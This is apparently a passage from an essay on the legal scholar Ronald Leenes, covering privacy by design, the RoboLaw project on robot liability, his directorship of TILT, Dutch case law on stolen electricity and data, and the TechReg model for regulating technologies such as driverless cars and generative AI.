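The draft General Data Protection Regulation adopted privacy by design without explaining how to apply it. Koops and Leenes (2014), in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*, examined what the duty would mean in practice for online businesses. The obstacle is open norms, the same one Leenes had identified in 2010. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017) later summarised the argument in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, writing that software can blur faces, delete data after use and enforce some limits on access and purpose. Going much further is difficult, and for some key principles perhaps impossible, because legislators deliberately left many provisions open.

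The PRIME software, for example, could delete a customer's address on an agreed date because she and the shop had already turned a vague principle into a precise instruction. It could not have worked out how long the shop reasonably needed the address. The regulation also allows some processing only if the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh the organisation's legitimate interests, and somebody has to weigh them. The argument therefore allows for tools like PRIME, but it suggests that a company using them would still have to make judgements of its own.

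The EU kept the duty in the final text as Article 25, but complaints about vagueness continued. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, compared talking about privacy by design to talking about "democracy by design" without specifying which kind of democracy.

### RoboLaw

RoboLaw, a European project that began in 2012, studied whether existing law could cope with robots and how robots affect the norms and values people care about. According to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), it cost 1.9 million euros, of which the European Commission paid 1.4 million. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa coordinated the work, and Tilburg was a partner. The consortium published its guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later.

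RoboLaw studied automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots separately, as its *Final Report Summary* explains. It rejected both a single code for all robots and the view that existing law was always good enough. Tilburg, which was responsible for the cars, concluded in its ethical analysis that safety may sometimes matter less than freedom, privacy, equality or the pleasure of driving. In its legal analysis, it found a distinct possibility that manufacturers would hold back automated cars for fear of having to pay for accidents. It suggested that insurance could reduce this fear while leaving manufacturers with a reason to build safe cars. It also recommended serious consideration of the Swedish system, in which victims generally claim from the insurer of their own vehicle without first establishing who was at fault.

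For surgical robots, the consortium recommended special training and a European certificate for surgeons, because the rules on medical devices covered the machine but not the operator's skill. For prostheses, it proposed alternatives to ordinary product liability. Maurice Schellekens wrote the guidelines' chapter on self-driving cars, so it is uncertain how much Leenes himself contributed to Tilburg's study.

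Leenes was, however, the first author of the article that presented the project's main conclusions, which appeared in March 2017. Leenes and colleagues defined a robot by its ability to execute a program in order to carry out a task. This makes even a traffic light a robot, and they accepted that it differs from a driverless car only in complexity. They then used Lessig's modalities to organise four dilemmas:

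- Law: rules should be general enough to outlast a particular technology, but precise enough to give people certainty.
- Market: liability should protect victims without discouraging useful inventions.
- Social norms: regulators can follow public attitudes to robots or try to change them.
- Technology: built-in rules are effective, but their legitimacy may be doubtful.

On liability, the authors proposed separating safety from compensation. Technical standards would set how safe a product must be, and an insurance or compensation scheme would pay victims. They cited American aviation, where a 1994 law limited manufacturers' liability and accidents fell, apparently because users invested more in safety. However, they also mentioned in a footnote that Volvo's chief executive announced in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The prospect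 of liability had therefore not deterred every manufacturer. The EU has since kept product liability and widened it. A 2024 directive, which replaces the 1985 directive the authors discussed, expressly treats software as a product.

The dilemma about law arose partly from old categories. Policy treated therapy as acceptable and enhancement as suspect, but the motors in a prosthetic arm can be stronger than human muscles. A device surgically fixed to someone's skeleton is also hard to classify as a mere thing. Leenes and colleagues argued that it should have the same protection against search and seizure as the rest of the body.

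### Laws for robots and laws in robots

In 2014 Leenes and the philosopher Federica Lucivero published *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, on regulating robots' behaviour through their design. They began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as the rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Roboticists had neglected these laws because they seemed futuristic, and had worked on more concrete problems, such as avoiding obstacles.

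Laws for robots are addressed to people, since a robot has no legal capacity to act and only its designers, producers and users can obey or break the law. Laws in robots are norms that designers build into the machine so that its behaviour complies with them. The two are connected because a legislature that wants driverless cars to respect traffic law has to make their designers put it into the software.

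Leenes and colleagues developed the point in 2017, in response to a draft European Parliament report which had said that Asimov's laws could not be converted into machine code. If the report meant legal norms in general, they thought its position unsustainable, because a driverless car that cannot follow traffic rules should not be on the road. But a fixed list of rules would not be enough. A car hardcoded to drive on the right could not enter the United Kingdom, so cars would need to be able to switch rules at the border and adopt new ones when the law changed.

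This is compatible with the argument about privacy law because the kinds of rule differ. Rules on informed consent are often less precise than the rule on which side of the road to drive. The authors asked whether a patient must consent to every significant decision of a care robot or only once, during setup, and who should consent for a child. Traffic law also contains open norms, such as the duty not to endanger others, so the contrast is not complete.

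Care robots also raised Brownsword's objection about choice again. An insurance company that owned such a robot might program it to push a patient towards a lifestyle the company approved of. The 2017 article describes a more encouraging experiment with a smart home for a man with dementia. The system turned off the cooker or the taps if he left them running for some time, but he could override it. It made him safer and left him some control, so it was closer to a speed bump than to a bollard. The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override their output or stop them.

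## Directing TILT, editing and the textbook of 2026

Leenes became director of TILT in September 2015 and handed over to Saskia Lavrijssen in February 2022. In TILT's annual report for 2021 and 2022 (TILT, 2023), he put his tenure at seven and a half years, about a year longer than the time between those dates. By 2021 the institute had grown to about 80 staff, including lawyers, sociologists, political scientists and economists. Its master's programme in law and technology attracted 150 to 170 students a year.

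The institute's research strategy concerned sociotechnical change, meaning the change in social practices that comes with a technology rather than the device itself. TILT distinguishes two ways this change affects the law. New practices can force lawyers to rethink existing rules, such as liability rules when cars drive themselves. Regulators can also use the technology, for example by letting AI make regulatory decisions. The strategy thus covered both Koops's chair in the regulation of technology and Leenes's in regulation by technology. Tilburg's entry for a chapter by Leenes, *Regulating new technologies in times of change* (2019), lists forty researchers in the research programme and names Inge Graef as principal investigator.

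Leenes's successor, Lavrijssen, thanked him for keeping TILT in a leading position in research and teaching. His own account is more mixed. He was glad of the new research projects and the remote teaching during the pandemic, but wrote that by the end of 2021 the department's management was "falling apart at its seams". One head of department and one managing director could not run such a large group with so little administrative support. The two had therefore begun to hand management tasks to three research clusters, each with a young leader, and Lavrijssen kept the clusters.

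Leenes is still a full professor. According to Tilburg University, he supervises six doctoral students and sits on an advisory committee on automated applications at SIVI, a standards organisation for Dutch insurers. An online directory entry, *Dr. Ronald Leenes*, lists him as academic director of the master's programme, but his Tilburg page does not mention this post.

### Edited books and a free journal

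TILT helps to organise Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), an annual conference in Brussels. The conference's book series publishes a selection of the submitted papers after peer review. Leenes edited several volumes with various co-editors, including Serge Gutwirth and Paul de Hert. The 2021 volume, which he edited with de Hert and Dara Hallinan, came from the January 2020 conference and covered the effects of artificial intelligence on privacy, data protection and other fundamental rights. The same three edited the 2022 volume, on enforcing rights.

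Leenes also edited the *Research handbook on EU data protection law* (2022) with Eleni Kosta and Irene Kamara. Its subjects include consent, automation in the courts, and data protection as performance-based regulation, in which the law prescribes a result and lets organisations decide how to achieve it. Such regulation resembles the duty of care that he and Prins proposed for technology companies in 2006.

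In 2019 Leenes founded the journal *Technology and Regulation* with the help of colleagues, and its *Contact* page lists him as editor-in-chief. Academic publishers usually charge either readers, through subscriptions, or authors, through a fee for each article. In the journal's opening editorial, *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, Leenes (2019) objected to both. Tilburg has no science departments and did not subscribe to the journals of ACM and IEEE, the two big computing and engineering societies, though he needed them for his European projects. Author fees, meanwhile, favour researchers whose grants cover them.

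His journal charges neither authors nor readers. A new department of the law school, which united TILT with its law and economics counterpart, TILEC, took on the costs with a grant from the university. Scholars elsewhere help by reviewing articles. The journal can stay free only as long as Tilburg is willing to fund it.

### Stolen electricity and stolen data

The editorial begins with a dentist in The Hague who tampered with his electricity meter. The Dutch Criminal Code described theft as taking away a "good", which lawyers understood as something a thief could carry off. In 1921 the Supreme Court looked instead at the provision's purpose, which was to protect people's assets. Electricity has value, and people can control, transfer and accumulate it, so the court held that the dentist had stolen it. Legal scholars were divided, because courts are supposed to read criminal law strictly.

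In 1982 the court used the same reasoning to bring money in a bank account under the word "good". Computer files were harder, because someone who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. An appeal court nevertheless applied the electricity reasoning to copied source code in 1983. The Supreme Court decided otherwise in two cases in the mid-1990s, one about a PIN code that a robber had extorted and the other about files that a network manager had copied. It held that the data were not goods, because the victims still had them. In 2012 it considered the case of a player of the online game RuneScape who had been forced by attackers to hand over a virtual mask and amulet. These objects were also data, but only one player could have them at a time, so the court decided that this was theft.

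Leenes uses these cases to show that courts cope with new things by widening or narrowing an old concept in light of its purpose. But the old law was much harder to apply to computers than to electricity, and the courts had help from the legislature. In 1993 it amended the offence of extortion to cover valuable data, because it had concluded that data were not goods. The 2012 ruling also created a new uncertainty, since courts now have to decide in each case whether the data are more like electricity or a copied file.

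The cases bear on an old dispute about whether technology law is a subject at all. At a conference in Chicago in 1996, the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared cyberlaw to a "law of the horse". He argued that a course collecting cases about people who sell horses or get kicked by them would miss the general principles of contract and tort. Lessig replied that cyberspace could teach lawyers about the limits of law and the power of code. Leenes thought Murray was probably right that this reply did not answer Easterbrook's main points. Leenes himself argued that the field does more than collect legal rules, because it also studies how to regulate technology, by law or by other means.

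In his 2026 textbook, Leenes writes that until fairly recently his law school did not think technology deserved specific attention from lawyers, and that many there frown on people who take a professional interest in it.

### The course behind *Regulating the new*

*Regulating the new* grew out of Leenes's master's course Regulation, Ethics, Acceptance, Legitimacy (REAL). When he redesigned the course in 2022, students complained about the number and difficulty of the academic papers, so he decided to write a book for them. He was already teaching an early version of the book's central model in 2020, as a former student recalls in Lexpera Blog's *Law and Technology in Tilburg in the shadow of COVID19*. The student found the course the most impressive in the programme and the hardest for beginners. About 100 people took it over Zoom. They had short recorded clips to watch before each lecture,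 and a timetable divided the lecture into ten-minute parts.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Leenes was working on the book. He thought that take-home exams almost invited students to use such tools, so he moved part of the assessment to a board and card game. Teams of five play the European Commission, analyse an innovation and choose a set of measures to guide it. They play under pressure and have little opportunity to consult a chatbot, so he can be relatively certain that the work is their own, though it is presumably harder to tell what each student could have done alone.

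Leenes used AI extensively to produce the book. ChatGPT and later Claude helped him brainstorm, structure and edit the text, for which he takes full responsibility. He points out that English is his second language and that he had few resources for producing a free book. He used Google's NotebookLM to make chapter summaries, review questions and podcasts. The podcasts contain mistakes, which he asks students to spot as an exercise. He used other programs to make an audiobook and an album of songs based on the chapters.

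### A new definition of regulation

In 2010 Leenes used Black's definition of regulation as an attempt to alter other people's behaviour. He now follows the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who pointed out that this definition excludes airbags and fluoride in drinking water, because they reduce harm without changing what anyone does. Taken literally, it also includes a parent coaxing a child into eating vegetables.

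The working definition of 2026 deals with both problems. It covers sustained and focused attempts, directed at a sphere of social activity, to produce an outcome "in order to address a collective concern or problem", and does not mention behaviour. Yet the conclusion of the same chapter describes regulating as "any sustained, focused attempt to change others' behaviour towards some end", which again includes the vegetables example and excludes the airbag.

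The difference matters for private companies. Leenes counts Google and Meta among the most influential regulators, but a company that steers its users for profit does not obviously address a collective concern. The DVD region codes in his inaugural lecture fit the conclusion's wording better than they fit the working definition.

### The TechReg model and the driverless car

Leenes designed the TechReg model to slow down the demand for new rules that follows every new technology. He calls this demand a knee-jerk reaction and had earlier called it the "flawed law syndrome". The model sets out, in order, the questions a regulator should answer. The driverless car, one of his recurring examples, can illustrate each stage.

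The starting point is usually a new technology, though a note on the diagram reads "or anything, really", because the model would also work for other changes in society. The regulator first has to find out what the technology is for, who makes and uses it, and which of its features matter. The absence of a driver matters in a driverless car, for example, but not its colour or the number of its wheels. The regulator also has to consider the technology's wider effects. Early American railways kept their own times, so that Pittsburgh at one point had six. The need to coordinate trains eventually helped to standardise time for everyone.

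The next stage is to identify the issue that the technology raises. With self-driving cars, one issue is that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic was written on the assumption that every car has a driver, and another is who is liable when the car hits someone. Other harms are less direct, such as the long-term effect of personalised advertising on people's autonomy. Leenes admits that these two stages overlap, because a regulator needs some issue in mind to tell which features are relevant.

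How people frame a problem largely determines how they solve it. In March 2016 the head of Google's self-driving car programme urged the US Congress to replace the patchwork of state rules with a single national framework. If the patchwork is the problem, a national law is the obvious solution. A cyclist in Amsterdam might think the problem is a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert, and would probably prefer tests on Dutch streets. Regulators therefore have to consider how everyone with a stake experiences the change. The book includes a chapter on ethical theories to help with this.

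The regulator looks for a gap in existing law only after that. A new name can lead people to overlook old rules, as when they discussed e-commerce without noticing that the law on distance selling might already cover it. Companies that want rules to suit them may also describe the facts so that there appears to be a gap, as Leenes suspects Uber of doing. For the car, a rule that requires a human driver plausibly creates a gap. Liability is a less obvious gap, since an injured cyclist can already make a claim under ordinary law.

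A gap does not by itself justify intervention. Leenes accepts reasons such as market failure, risk, harm to rights, justice and the wish for democratic control. The danger to other road users is an obvious reason to regulate driverless cars, but the regulator also has to consider the harm a new rule might do, for instance by delaying cars that would cause fewer accidents. Whether to intervene depends partly on a society's attitude to innovation. Under the precautionary principle, a manufacturer has to show that its car is safe before selling it, while under what supporters call permissionless innovation, it can sell the car without doing so and society deals with any damage later.

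The regulator next chooses the instruments. The version of the model that Leenes taught in 2020 had Lessig's four modalities, but the book has eight, all beginning with the letter C. For driverless cars, they could work like this:

- Command: a law bans driverless cars that have not passed a safety test.
- Competition: a charge for empty cars gives taxi companies a reason to run fewer of them.
- Consensus: manufacturers agree on a common safety standard.
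- Communication: a public body publishes accident figures for each make of car.
- Contract: a city lets a company use its bus lanes in return for data on collisions.
- Claims: an injured cyclist sues the manufacturer.
- Code: the software keeps the car below the speed limit.
- Compensation: a no-fault insurance scheme pays victims.

*Regulatory Modalities, Instruments and Techniques* (Yeung and Ranchordás, 2024) uses only five of these eight categories: command, competition, communication, consensus and code. Leenes's three additions are useful for subjects such as cars, where much depends on who pays after an accident. But contracts, claims and most compensation schemes rely on law just as commands do, so the categories overlap. Leenes complained that technology hardly plays a role in a 2007 textbook by Bronwen Morgan and Yeung. That criticism would not apply to the 2024 chapter, which covers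 regulation by algorithms and appeared in a textbook with the same title as the 2007 one.

The last stages are enforcement and acceptance. A lawful, well-designed measure can still fail if people ignore it, resent it or find a way around it. Leenes therefore asks whether the right body made the rule in the right way, whether that body is accountable, and whether the people bound by the rule think it deserves obedience. The car example returns to a concern of his inaugural lecture. A speed limit in software largely enforces itself, but passengers may not know who set it or why.

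The model gives regulators a sequence of steps but leaves the judgements to them, so two regulators could follow every step and still disagree about whether to allow the same car.

### New rules for AI

Leenes now holds that the presence of technology is never in itself a reason to regulate. He draws on the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who argued that societies want to prevent harm whether or not technology causes it. Viruses and methane from cattle, for example, cause harm without it. New technology matters because it makes new practices possible, and existing rules may barely cover them. But Leenes thinks existing law can deal with a new technology more often than its novelty suggests, and that sometimes the world should adapt to the law as it stands.

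One of his examples is weak. In 2023 the songwriter T Bone Burnett and the film producer Jonathan Taplin called for new laws to protect artists from AI companies that use their work without permission or payment. Leenes responds with a US Supreme Court decision from the same year, in which a photographer won a copyright case over Andy Warhol's image of the musician Prince. He notes that the courts needed no special rule on AI to decide it, but the case had nothing to do with AI, so it is little help in deciding whether a company may train a model on millions of pictures.

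Leenes calls ChatGPT revolutionary and writes that generative AI systems are causing radical changes in society. This is consistent with his caution about new rules, because in his model a major change is a reason to begin the analysis but does not determine its result. He also argues that new technology often forces lawyers to rethink their concepts, so he is less conservative than his warnings might suggest.

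Others have called for a bolder response. In 2024 Tilburg University announced *Regulating the Synthetic Society*, a book on generative AI by his TILT colleague Bart van der Sloot, under the headline "Disruptive AI calls for a disruptive legal response". The American scholar Ryan Calo had argued in 2015 that robots need their own body of law because they can cause physical harm and behave in ways nobody planned, and because people tend to treat them as social beings. In February 2019 the European Parliament regretted that there was still no proposal to update the liability rules for AI and robots.

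The best argument for acting early is the Collingridge dilemma, which Leenes himself discussed in a 2019 editorial. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what will need changing. By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. A regulator who completes every stage of the TechReg model could therefore finish too late. Leenes saw the urgency, and warned in the same editorial that technology was developing rapidly and that power was accumulating in a small number of companies. He also quoted Brownsword's remark that the traditional way of fitting new things into old law belongs to the age of the horse.

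Like Leenes, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, rejects the idea that rapid technological change demands rapid lawmaking. But the article is more sceptical of law than he is, and treats it as a threat from which the future needs protection. Leenes wants regulators to understand a problem before they act, and most of his book is about what they can do once they understand it.

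The EU has tried both approaches. It extended its old product liability rules to software, much as the Dutch Supreme Court extended theft to electricity, and it wrote a new law, the AI Act, for AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Leenes could cite this as a case of regulating before understanding the technology. Supporters of early action could reply that legislators could add those rules quickly because a draft already existed.
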